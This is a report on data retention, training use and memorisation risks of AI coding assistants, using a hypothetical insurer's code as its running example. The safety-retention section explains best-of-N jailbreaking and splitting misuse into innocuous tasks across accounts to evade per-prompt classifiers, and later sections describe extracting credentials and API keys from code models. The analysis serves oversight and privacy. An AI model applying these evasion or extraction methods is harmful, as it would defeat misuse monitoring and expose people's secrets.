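Even then, Copilot may pass the prompt to another model host, and the prompt can include passwords or query results that the insurer never stored in the repository. An employer that hosts its code in the cloud therefore has a fair reason to choose an assistant from the company that already holds the code, but little reason to let staff use any assistant they like. This argument hardly applies to Goldman's traders, whose sensitive material was client flows and positions.

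Bans also have drawbacks. KIberblick reports that work at Goldman's affected desks has slowed down again, and Samsung went back to outside tools after three years of promoting its own. Restricting agents by role, as Goldman has done, avoids some of these drawbacks and keeps agents away from people who handle client information all day. But the engineers' own prompts still leave the bank for Anthropic's and GitHub's services.

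## What do providers keep, for how long, and who can read it?

Anthropic and OpenAI keep business customers' API prompts for up to 30 days by default. But a provider may keep the same prompt for years, or not at all, depending on the account, the feature, the model and whether an automated scanner flagged the prompt.

### Why providers store prompts

Some features need storage to work. A developer can return to yesterday's chat only if the provider kept it. In batch processing, a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, so Anthropic keeps that data for 29 days. OpenAI's Responses API stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer's software disables storage.

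Providers also keep conversations that developers share as feedback. When a developer reports a problem with Claude Code's feedback command, Anthropic keeps the conversation for five years. If the developer agrees to share a transcript after one of the tool's satisfaction surveys, Anthropic keeps it for up to six months. Either way, one developer's decision can keep the employer's code on Anthropic's servers long after the ordinary copy has been deleted.

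OpenAI logs all use of its API to enforce its rules and keeps the logs for 30 days by default, mainly to detect abuse. It says the logs may contain prompts, answers and the results of automated checks.

The law can also require a provider to keep data. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, for example, and a court can order a provider to preserve data it would otherwise delete.

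### Retention terms in 2026

The table is based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, including two Anthropic help pages, *How long do you store my organization's data?* for business customers and *How long do you store my data?* for consumers.

| Service | Consumer default | Business default | ZDR available? | Main exceptions | Terms and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 30 days with training off; up to 5 years with it on | 30 days | With approval, through commercial API keys or Claude Enterprise | Flagged sessions up to 2 years; feedback reports 5 years; covered models normally 30 days | Anthropic, May 2026; Anthropic, November 2026 |
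| Claude chat | Until deleted, then up to 30 days; training copies up to 5 years | Until deleted, then up to 30 days, or a period the organisation sets | No | Flagged chats up to 2 years; feedback 5 years | Anthropic, July 2026; Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Claude API | Not applicable | 30 days | With approval | Code execution up to 30 days; uploaded files until deleted or expired; flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic, June 2026; Anthropic, December 2026 |
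| OpenAI API | Not applicable | Abuse logs up to 30 days; some features store data until deleted | With approval | Images flagged as possible child abuse; stored files and conversations | OpenAI, November 2026 |

Developers who reach these models through GitHub Copilot or Cursor depend on that company's terms and on its agreements with the model hosts.

If the insurer's developer fixes the premium bug from a personal Max account with training switched on, Anthropic may keep the session about sixty times as long as it would under the business default. It keeps the long-lived copies in a "de-identified format", which protects the developer more than the employer, because the session still contains the insurer's pricing formula after the developer's name is removed.

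Anthropic can also keep business customers' transcripts for longer than 30 days. Its Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of how its staff use Claude. According to Anthropic, these include transcripts of Claude Code sessions that ran on employees' own machines. Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set a shorter or longer period. The API does not capture local sessions covered by ZDR.

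This is easy to miss because Anthropic's Claude Code documentation from May gives 30 days as the standard retention period for business users, and its API terms from early June mentioned six-year storage only for a feed of account activity. The passage on local transcripts came later. An insurer that approved Claude Code in the spring based on the 30-day figure should check the current setting.

### Automated scanning

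Software usually checks a prompt before any person does. Providers run classifiers, programs that score text for signs of forbidden use, such as building malware. A classifier can do this while the model is answering, so it doesn't need a stored copy of the text. OpenAI also runs these checks on zero data retention (ZDR) traffic.

If a classifier flags a prompt, Anthropic may keep the prompt and its answer for up to two years, and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The two-year limit also applies to customers with zero data retention (ZDR), whose prompts Anthropic would otherwise not store.

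Legitimate work can presumably trigger a flag. If the insurer's developer asks an agent to look for ways to break into the company's own login page, the request will look much like an attacker's, and the prompt may contain the login code and a password. Anthropic acknowledges that its classifiers raise false alarms and says it uses human review partly to clear them.

### Human review

Anthropic describes its rules for staff access most fully for its covered models, which are its most capable. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no Anthropic personnel can read the retained conversations. Only a small group of approved reviewers can gain access, and only through a controlled process, such as after an automated system has flagged the content. Each access is recorded in a log that reviewers cannot alter or suppress.

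These are sensible controls against a curious or dishonest employee. They are less useful to a customer that wants to check for itself, because Anthropic lets only "eligible organizations" view the access records. Other customers have to rely on Anthropic's account of what its log contains. Customer-managed encryption keys, which let the customer hold the key that unlocks the stored data, are also available only to eligible organizations.

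OpenAI promises ZDR customers that its staff cannot review their prompts and answers, with one exception. If a scanner flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for a person to examine, whatever the customer's settings. This should rarely affect source code, though agents sometimes send screenshots.

The employer may also be able to read the prompts. Anthropic's Compliance API exists partly for that purpose, so a developer who pastes something personal into a work account should assume that company administrators could retrieve it.

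### What zero data retention leaves out

Because Anthropic approves ZDR one organisation at a time, a customer can easily have developers whose work it does not cover. The standard Claude Enterprise plan does not include ZDR for Claude Code, and the customer's administrators cannot enable it themselves. If the insurer buys a smaller rival and sets up a new organisation for it under the same account, the rival's developers have no ZDR until Anthropic enables it for that organisation. Anthropic also warns that ZDR does not cover sessions in which a developer uses an API key from a different organisation.

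OpenAI also requires approval, and offers two levels. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes the customer's prompts and answers from the abuse logs but doesn't affect features that store data. ZDR also removes them from the logs, and it overrides requests to store responses. In return, the customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's rules.

The more common gap is in the features. Under Anthropic's ZDR, several of them still store data:

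- Batch processing holds requests for 29 days.
- Code execution, which runs programs on Anthropic's servers, may keep data for up to 30 days.
- Files uploaded through the Files API stay until the customer deletes them or they expire.
- Claude Managed Agents, which run on Anthropic's servers, keep transcripts of their sessions until the customer deletes them.

Anthropic tells ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block these features, and treats using them as a choice to give up ZDR for that data. A developer may make this choice without knowing it. For instance, newer versions of Claude's web search tool run code to filter their results, which puts them outside ZDR by default. The customer has to turn off the filtering to bring searches back under ZDR.

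When zero data retention (ZDR) is on for Claude Code on an Enterprise plan, Anthropic's servers disable several features that need stored prompts, and a developer who tries one gets an error message. An employer that builds its own tool on the API has to create an equivalent safeguard itself.

OpenAI's zero data retention (ZDR) option has similar gaps. If a ZDR customer uses OpenAI's file storage, batch or hosted conversation features, OpenAI may still keep data, in some cases until someone deletes it.

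Even eligible features can retain some data temporarily. An agent's requests repeat the conversation so far, so providers save the model's intermediate calculations on the opening part and reuse them, which is called prompt caching. OpenAI may keep these calculations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds its version in memory and deletes it soon after the cache expires. Neither company counts this as storing the prompt.

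The safety classifier results that Anthropic keeps under ZDR matter little to the insurer, since a score doesn't contain the pricing function. The usage statistics that Anthropic may keep from Claude Code if the customer has metrics logging switched on also matter little. The two-year retention of flagged sessions matters far more, because Anthropic may keep the code itself.

### The covered-model rule

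On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) for its most capable models. It now keeps prompts to these models, and their answers, for 30 days. The rule applies on every platform that offers the models, so customers cannot avoid it by buying Claude from a cloud company.

The list had grown to six models by early December: Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic's other models, including the Opus line, kept their existing terms.

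Most customers noticed no change, because Anthropic was already storing their prompts. Organisations with ZDR, however, had to choose between keeping it and using the strongest models. They can make that choice separately for each workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. The insurer could keep ZDR for the team that maintains its pricing code and turn on 30-day retention for the team that builds its public website. If a developer in a ZDR workspace calls Fable, the server normally refuses the request.

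Who holds the stored prompts depends on where the customer buys the model. Anthropic holds them for customers who buy from it directly or use Claude Platform on AWS, while the cloud company holds them for customers on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform. That may reassure an employer that already keeps its databases with Amazon or Google, but it still means a new stored copy.

Two days before the rule took effect, Anthropic promised in its API terms that it never retained conversation content "unless explicitly noted". By December, it promised that it did not retain it "by default", with covered models as the stated exception.

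### The safety case for keeping prompts

Anthropic argues that some misuse can't be detected from any single request. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. If each variation has an independent 1 in 500 chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A classifier that checks each prompt in isolation may flag none of them, but checking a month of stored prompts together will reveal hundreds of nearly identical attempts.

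Espionage and extortion campaigns are harder to detect. An attacker can divide the work into tasks that each look like ordinary programming, such as listing the machines on a network or writing a script that compresses files, and spread them across several accounts. The purpose becomes clear only when someone examines the tasks together.

Monitoring for misuse is relevant even to a bank or an insurer. Neither is likely to run an espionage campaign, but an attacker who steals its API key can run one in its name. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published by Anthropic on 1 September, reported that some of the attempted misuse the company had seen involved stolen or misused credentials belonging to business customers. It argued that such theft is hard to detect without watching for abnormal traffic. This monitoring also helps the customer, which may have no other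 sign that someone has its key.

As a middle course, Anthropic could in principle count suspicious classifier scores from each account without storing any text, since it already keeps classifier results under zero data retention. This would probably catch many best-of-N attacks. It would do much less against a campaign made of harmless-looking tasks, because each task would score low and investigators would have no text to search once they knew what to look for.

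Anthropic's published evidence for storing prompts for 30 days is weak. Its announcement refers to "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse but does not give the number of cases that were found only through stored prompts. Anthropic's explanation of how storage helps is plausible, and OpenAI's is nearly the same, but it is still unclear how much 30 days of storage improves safety.

### Why customers objected

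Anthropic says that the companies it consulted generally understood the reason for the data retention rule, but that many still found it hard to use the models it applied to. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) also describes pushback from businesses that wanted to use the models with sensitive information.

Part of the difficulty was contractual, because a provider that stores a customer's data is a new supplier that the customer may have to disclose. A bank might have to notify all of its clients, amend their contracts and add the provider to its audits before a developer could send a prompt to Fable. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the bank could argue that the provider stored nothing, which made much of this work easier.

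Other customers worried about who would read the data. Lawyers handle privileged documents, banks hold information that could move share prices, and drug companies receive confidential safety reports. Rules often limit who may see such material, and the customer's own staff have the necessary training and clearance. *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* in Help Net Security explains that an outside reviewer was a problem for these firms even if that person behaved perfectly.

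Such rules apply less often to source code itself, so the objection applies to coding agents mainly because of the other data in their prompts. If the insurer's agent queries a database to reproduce the premium bug, the results could include customers' ages and medical conditions.

Storing prompts also exposes them to theft. Encryption and access logs lower the risk, but a month of prompts from many large companies is a very attractive target. Anthropic's controls deal mostly with misuse by its own staff, but customers also have to consider outsiders who break in.

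There are good arguments both for and against retaining prompts, and the disagreement is mainly about who should carry the risk. Retention protects possible victims of misuse, mostly people the customer doesn't know, but the customer suffers most of the harm if the stored prompts leak.

### What replaced "Legacy ZDR"

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), announced alongside Fable 5.1. Anthropic's documentation now calls the original arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". EFS has replaced Legacy ZDR only for the strongest models, those on the covered list, and Legacy ZDR is still available for the rest.

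Under EFS, prompts and answers go into storage that the customer controls in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. They send any alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything.

An employer that wants storage in its own cloud, encryption under its own keys and fully automated review has to choose each option separately. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Some features stop working. For example, the Batch API rejects new jobs and Anthropic's hosted agents don't run.

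Anthropic built EFS with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important worldwide. Help Net Security notes that these customers were a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. Unlike a large bank, a medium-sized insurer may not have a security team that can investigate an alert at night, and might have preferred Anthropic's reviewers to do it.

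Another drawback of sending alerts to the customer is that the people misusing the model may run the customer's systems and receive the warning themselves. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which should keep out most such customers, but a respectable company could still have a dishonest administrator.

In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable 5 and 5.1 until EFS was ready, an exemption that its July version of the rule had not mentioned. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the public beta of EFS opened in late November.

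Anthropic's December documentation still requires 30 days' retention for all six covered models unless the customer has EFS or Anthropic's express permission. Headlines like Willing's, which reported that Anthropic was dropping the requirement, overstated the change. The Stack reported more accurately in September that customers would still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

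Critics therefore dispute the name. Before the launch, Popular AI (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* that where a mandatory copy is stored is a separate question from whether one exists. That is right, and it matters to the insurer. EFS removes the copy from Anthropic's servers and stops Anthropic's staff from accessing it, but the insurer must now protect its own store of prompts, full of source code and perhaps passwords. It would not have this store under Legacy ZDR.

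### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI used the dispute to distinguish itself from Anthropic. It said on 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models, and it previewed a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) described the move as a way to compete with Anthropic.

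OpenAI's system looks a lot like EFS, which Anthropic announced two weeks later. For ZDR customers, the content stays in storage the customer controls while automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If the systems find one, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. This partly solves the problem of the dishonest administrator, because someone outside the customer's organisation also gets a warning.

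By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed ZDR with Private Safety Processing as available. It requires customers to set up their own storage, so Popular AI's complaint about EFS applies to it too.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from particular customers for particular models after telling them in writing, but it publishes no list of models that always require retention. Under "Private Retention", one of the two forms of withdrawal it describes, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and no person may review the content unless the law requires it. The logs may include a sample of ordinary requests as well as flagged ones.

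"Safety Retention" is more intrusive but narrower. OpenAI can impose it only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and its staff may read that content.

Anthropic's rule has the advantage of being predictable because customers can see in advance which models it covers. OpenAI's terms don't affect most ZDR customers, but a customer can't tell from them whether it will be an exception. Before building a product on an OpenAI model, the insurer may want to ask how much notice it would get if it were made an exception.

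## When are prompts used to train models?

Even if the insurer negotiated strict storage terms with every provider, its pricing method could still end up in training data if one developer worked from a personal plan. As of late 2026, GitHub, Anthropic and OpenAI do not train on business customers' prompts unless the customer agrees. On personal accounts, GitHub and OpenAI may train on prompts unless the user opts out, and Anthropic asks each user to choose.

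### From prompt to training data

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, to make some outputs more likely and others less likely. Suppose the insurer's developer uses Copilot on a personal plan, and Copilot suggests a line of code that adds a surcharge for customers over 80. The developer accepts the line but changes 80 to 75 to match the insurer's real rule.

The provider first selects data, using software that has to leave out business accounts and users who have opted out. The software may then keep only sessions that look useful, such as those in a programming language the model handles badly.

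GitHub then runs filters that look for API keys, passwords, access tokens and personal data, according to *Only with opt-out* from the German technology site heise. Like the filter on shared Claude Code transcripts, these may miss a plain database password.

Providers also remove identifiers. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub promises to de-identify or aggregate personal data "when possible", but the surcharge rule would stay because it isn't personal data.

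The provider can then train on the result in at least two ways. In fine-tuning, it treats the corrected line as a good answer and adjusts the model to make that line more likely after similar code. In reinforcement learning, it uses developers' reactions as a score, so that the model produces more suggestions like those they kept and fewer like those they rejected. Fine-tuning should worry an employer more, because it trains the model to produce the insurer's own text, while reinforcement learning mostly scores text the model wrote itself. GitHub collects data that would suit either method, but did not specify in its announcement which it uses.

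Some training is much less likely to expose confidential code. Anthropic also wants users' data to improve its systems for detecting harmful content, and a classifier that outputs only a score can't reproduce the code it was trained on.

### Why providers want coding sessions

A session with a coding assistant can show what the programmer asked for, which attempts failed and why. Public repositories rarely show this, since they mostly contain finished code. Sessions also often include a test result that shows whether the last attempt worked. Few other conversations give a provider such clear evidence of whether an answer was right. Someone who asks a chatbot for a holiday plan, for example, may leave without saying whether it was useful.

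Providers are also short of new text, which gives them a reason to train on their customers' prompts. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers admit to having already scraped as much English from the web as they could.

GitHub has offered some evidence that training on usage data helps. It built its first Copilot models from public data and hand-written code samples, and later added data from Microsoft employees' use of the tool. Developers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. GitHub gave no figures, and a higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better code, since developers also accept suggestions that turn out to be wrong.

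### GitHub's change of April 2026

On 25 March 2026 GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train models on "interaction data" from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. Copilot Business and Enterprise were exempt, and heise reported that students and teachers who get Pro for free were too. Anyone who had already refused to let GitHub collect data for product improvement stayed opted out. By November, training was also on by default for Max, a newer personal plan, according to Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review*.

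GitHub listed seven kinds of data that it may collect:

- answers and suggestions that the user accepts or modifies
- what the user sends to Copilot, including code snippets shown to the model
- the code around the cursor
- comments and documentation that the user writes
- file names, the structure of the repository and how the user moves around it
- the user's interactions with features such as chat and inline suggestions
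- thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

GitHub also promised not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. The promise does not cover the code that Copilot sends to the model while a developer works on a private project, which counts as interaction data. GitHub's terms of service define an input to include "code in your workspace" as well as the conversation history. GitHub may therefore train on the insurer's pricing function if it arrives in a prompt from a personal plan, even though it promised not to train on the stored copy. The promise fully protects only projects that nobody opens with Copilot. An agent that reads whole files could send much of an active project within a few weeks.

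GitHub may share the data with affiliated companies, including Microsoft, and the user's opt-out applies to them too. It isn't allowed to give the data to outside model makers for their own training, so Anthropic can answer a Copilot prompt with a Claude model but can't train on the prompt.

An opt-out applies from the day the user makes it, so it does not undo earlier training. It also covers only what passes through AI features, so users can't use it to keep GitHub from training on code they have published in public repositories.

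Before the change, GitHub told individual users that neither it nor its affiliates would train on their prompts or code by default, and that users could not turn such training on. According to Classmethod's *I checked the settings since interaction data from GitHub Copilot Free/Pro/Pro+* (2026), GitHub at first trained only on Free users' data, then excluded every plan, and has now gone back to training on data from personal plans. An employer that approved Copilot Pro in early March because GitHub didn't train on its users' data would have been relying on outdated information by the end of April. GitHub's terms require 30 days' notice of material changes, but that notice goes to the account holder, who on a personal plan is the employee.

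### The argument over opting out

GitHub defended the default as normal in the industry. Heise reported that the company pointed to similar terms at Microsoft, Anthropic and the toolmaker JetBrains. GitHub argued that data from a wider range of developers would help its models reflect how people really work, and that better models would benefit everyone. Users who opt out keep all of Copilot's features.

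The blog post *Opt out is not consent* (2026) rejects the comparison with other companies and treats it as evidence of a bad habit across the industry. Its author, who uses AI tools every day, thinks GitHub should have explained what it wanted and asked first. The author also objects that individuals who pay for Pro or Pro+ get weaker protection than companies do, and that GitHub's notification email had no direct link to the setting.

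Other users told GitHub that they wanted to opt out for particular repositories, according to heise, but the setting covers the whole account. This is a problem for a freelance developer who would share a hobby project but has promised a client confidentiality. Some users also asked for a discount in return for their data.

The announcement drew 275 thumbs-down reactions and 12 upvotes, according to Tenki, which sells a code-review tool. People angry about a change are more likely to react to it, so these counts are weak evidence of what most Copilot users want. Most users probably never made a decision. As King and colleagues point out, people tend to leave defaults alone, particularly when they can't see the effect.

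GitHub's results with Microsoft employees support its claim that the data is useful, but they don't show that GitHub needs to collect it without asking. An opt-in programme would probably bring in less data from a less varied group of people, which would be a disadvantage for GitHub, but the critics are right that leaving a setting untouched is poor evidence of consent. Even a well-designed request wouldn't get the insurer's consent, because GitHub would be asking the developer.

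### Anthropic's change of 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations only if the user had opted in. On 28 August it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans. A pop-up asked existing users whether Anthropic could use their chats and coding sessions to improve its models, and new users would be asked when they signed up. The original deadline was 28 September, but Anthropic later moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that date, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

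Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice, while King and colleagues classify it as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's approach is still more open than GitHub's, since nobody could keep using Claude without seeing the question. But a developer who wanted to get back to work might have clicked through it without thinking about whose code was in the session.

Anthropic keeps the data for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if the user refuses. The new terms apply to new sessions and to old ones that the user resumes, so they would cover a session from July 2025 if a developer reopened it after accepting the terms with training on. Users can change their choice later, and Anthropic does not use deleted conversations in future training.

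The change covers Claude Code on these personal plans, but not Anthropic's commercial services, including Claude bought through Amazon's or Google's cloud. Anthropic revised its privacy policy again in July 2026 but kept the training choice.

If the user allows training, Anthropic may use the whole conversation. The company excludes raw content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as Google Drive, unless someone copies it into the conversation. This exclusion protects code less than office documents, because Claude Code can open the insurer's pricing file directly from the laptop, without a connector. The file then presumably counts as part of the conversation.

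### OpenAI, Cursor and Google

OpenAI may train on what individuals submit to ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The opt-out applies to new conversations. OpenAI does not train on data from ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or the API by default, but an organisation can choose to share its prompts and answers for all of its work or for one project. The insurer should therefore check who can change that setting.

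At Cursor, the answer depends on whether Privacy Mode is on, which individual users need to check for themselves.

When King and colleagues examined Google's policies in May 2025, the company could train on conversations with its Gemini chatbot by default. Human reviewers could also read some of these conversations, and Google kept the reviewed chats for three years, separated from the user's account. Google warned users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that Gemini was still collecting conversations for improvement in September 2026. These terms concern the chatbot, so developers using Google's coding tools would need to check the terms for their product and plan.

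### Feedback buttons

A developer can also make a conversation available for training by rating an answer. If a user who has opted out of training clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

Anthropic has a similar rule, and it extends to business customers. According to *Is my data used for training*, which covers its commercial products, the company can store the whole conversation and train on it if a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic first separates the feedback from the user's and customer's IDs.

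A developer may click thumbs-down because of one bad line in a conversation that could also contain a pricing file and a database password from an hour earlier. Similar-looking feedback requests can also have different consequences. Anthropic rules out training on transcripts that developers share after Claude Code's satisfaction survey, but it doesn't rule this out for thumbs ratings. An employer that tells staff "our business account doesn't train on our code" should also tell them not to rate answers in sessions that contain confidential material.

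### What Stanford researchers found in the privacy policies

King and colleagues at Stanford University made the broadest comparison of these terms. They chose six American members of an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They started with each company's main privacy policy in May 2025 and followed its links to other relevant documents. They also opened a new account with each chatbot to collect the terms shown to users. They classified the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each classification.

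The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The companies typically exclude business customers' data, an arrangement the researchers call a two-tiered system. Important details were scattered across several documents, and the researchers had to read six for OpenAI alone. Only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training.

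The evidence is less uniform than the headline finding. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their summary table lists Amazon's default as "not specified". They also write that Google does not give users a clear way to opt out, but their table indicates that it does.

A larger limitation is that the researchers studied companies' policies rather than their practices. Many of the policies state only that a company "may" train on chats. King and colleagues generally assume that it does, which is sensible for a cautious user but doesn't show that any particular conversation was used for training. The study also covers consumer chatbots and personal information, not coding tools. It doesn't examine how a company would recognise a trade secret such as a pricing formula, which a filter for phone numbers wouldn't remove.

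King and colleagues recommended that lawmakers require companies to get users' permission before training on their chats. The industry has since moved away from asking permission first. About seven months after the study appeared, Microsoft's GitHub began training on data from personal Copilot plans by default. James's list from September 2026 includes chatbots from five of the study's six companies, along with xAI's Grok. The study includes Anthropic's change, which came just before publication.

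### Consent from someone who doesn't own the code

All of these settings let the person using the account decide what happens to the code, but at work that person usually doesn't have that right. In most countries an employer owns the code that its employees write for their jobs, as the blogger Don Ho (2026) points out, so an employee generally has no authority to license it to Microsoft for training. Yet GitHub applies the opt-out to each user rather than to the organisation (Ho, 2026), and the software that selects the training data can't check whether the developer had the right to choose the setting.

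GitHub has dealt with part of the problem. According to Ho's account of its FAQ, it never trains on data from users whose accounts belong to a paying organisation, or on data from a paying organisation's repositories. If the insurer keeps its code in a paid GitHub organisation, GitHub should not train on that code even when a developer opens it with a personal Copilot plan.

The protection fails if the insurer keeps its code on its own server and the developer uses a personal GitHub account with no link to the company. GitHub then has little evidence that the code belongs to an insurer. A contractor with a personal subscription might create the same problem. With Claude Code, the exemption depends on the plan the developer signs in with, regardless of who owns the code.

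GitHub's terms make users responsible for ensuring they have the right to post content they did not create, and require them to cover GitHub's costs if their use of the service leads to a claim. An employee who ignored a pop-up may therefore have accepted a risk involving the employer's code without either the employee or the employer knowing.

Some employers have responded with rules. Washington State University approves Copilot for its own code only through Business or Enterprise licences that it manages. Under WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy*, staff may use a personal plan only if they have turned training off and got written approval in advance. The university still has to trust them to leave the setting off. A managed licence avoids this problem because it has no option to allow training, as Classmethod found when it checked a Copilot Business account.

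## Can one company's code reappear in answers to another?

Suppose one of the insurer's developers does use a personal plan with training switched on, and a developer at a rival insurer later asks the same assistant to write a premium calculation. The first insurer's pricing method can turn up in the answer only if four things happen in turn:

1. The provider stores the prompt.
2. The provider selects it for training, and its filters leave the code in.
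3. The model memorises the code, so that it can reproduce the code itself and hasn't merely picked up general habits from it.
4. Someone at another company sends a request that draws the code out.

A business account normally blocks the second step by contract, and zero data retention (ZDR) normally blocks the first as well. Customers have no setting that controls the last two steps, which depend on how the provider trains the model and what other users ask it.

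### What counts as memorisation

The usual definition of memorization comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when prompted with k tokens that come directly before it in the training data. The model must choose the most likely token at each step. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context.

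This definition is easy to test, but it can produce both false positives and false negatives. Pappu, Porter and colleagues point out in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024) that a model given "range(10" will add a closing bracket whether or not it ever saw that line. They therefore count an example as memorised only if the model reproduces it exactly or almost exactly and a control model that never trained on it does not. The original definition also misses a copy with one variable renamed, even though such a copy could still expose the insurer's code.

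### The exposure measure

A model can hold a secret without offering it as its first answer. To measure how close a secret is to coming out, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted random secrets in training data. They then ranked every value a secret could have had by how probable the trained model found it, and calculated:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

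In one experiment, the researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. The planted number ranked first, and log₂ of 1 is 0, so its exposure was about 30 − 0 = 30 bits, the highest possible. If it had ranked thousandth, its exposure would have been about 30 − 10 = 20 bits. A number the model had never seen would typically rank near the middle, for an exposure of about 1 bit. Each extra bit roughly halves the number of guesses an attacker needs.

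Even at maximum exposure, the model didn't produce the planted number by default. The number starts with 2, but the model's most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0. A casual user would therefore have missed the number, though an attacker able to compare candidate numbers could have identified it.

The same researchers tested Smart Compose, Google's feature for finishing sentences in emails, which was trained on billions of word sequences. A phrase that they planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase but was still far too low for the phrase to be extracted. Phrases that appeared once in a billion sequences left no measurable trace. But a translation model trained on only 100,000 sentence pairs fully memorised a number that appeared four times. These models are tiny by today's standards, so the thresholds are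 not a reliable guide to current coding assistants.

### Repetition, size and context

The 2022 study used bigger models, the GPT-Neo family, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters and public training data. Carlini and colleagues took passages of up to 500 tokens from that data, gave the models all but the last 50 tokens (about 25 words), and counted how often the models completed the passage exactly.

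The models rarely reproduced strings that appeared only a few times in the training data, but the reproduction rate rose steadily as the number of copies climbed into the hundreds. A tenfold increase in model size raised the rate by 19 percentage points. Longer prompts also raised it. The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

Those percentages are high because the researchers chose many heavily repeated passages. They estimated that a model with 6 billion parameters had memorised at least 1% of its entire training data. To check that the models weren't simply good at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family of models trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

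The effect of context gives the insurer some protection. If code comes out only after 450 tokens of context, extracting it requires perhaps 40 lines of the insurer's file, which a rival normally doesn't have. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Copilot rarely produced memorised code in ordinary use, and mostly did so after long excerpts that closely resembled its training data. A former employee who kept part of the file would be better placed than a rival to extract more of it.

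### Code and credentials from public repositories

Coding assistants can reproduce other people's code. *Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (2024) describes Copilot producing code strikingly similar to work by the programmer Tim Davis. Models are most likely to reproduce licence texts, because so many projects contain the same ones, but *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that models also memorised some unique snippets.

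Coding assistants can also reveal credentials. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research on code models, mentions a team that extracted 2,702 hard-coded credentials (written directly into source code) from Copilot and 129 from Amazon's CodeWhisperer. The team took files from GitHub, masked the credentials and asked the assistants to fill the gaps. Another team wrote prompts meant to elicit private information from Copilot, and 43 of them, about 8%, succeeded.

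More recent models have the same weakness. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on API keys, 100 from each of five companies, and then tried to recover the keys from the models' answers alone. On average they recovered between 35 and 49 of every 100, with a range of 5 to 65 depending on the model and the type of key. They also obtained keys from GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Qwen model, all of which were already in use.

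Zhao and colleagues found every key they checked in public on GitHub, so the models could have learned those keys without seeing anybody's prompts. Finding them there also helped the researchers show that the models hadn't invented the keys.

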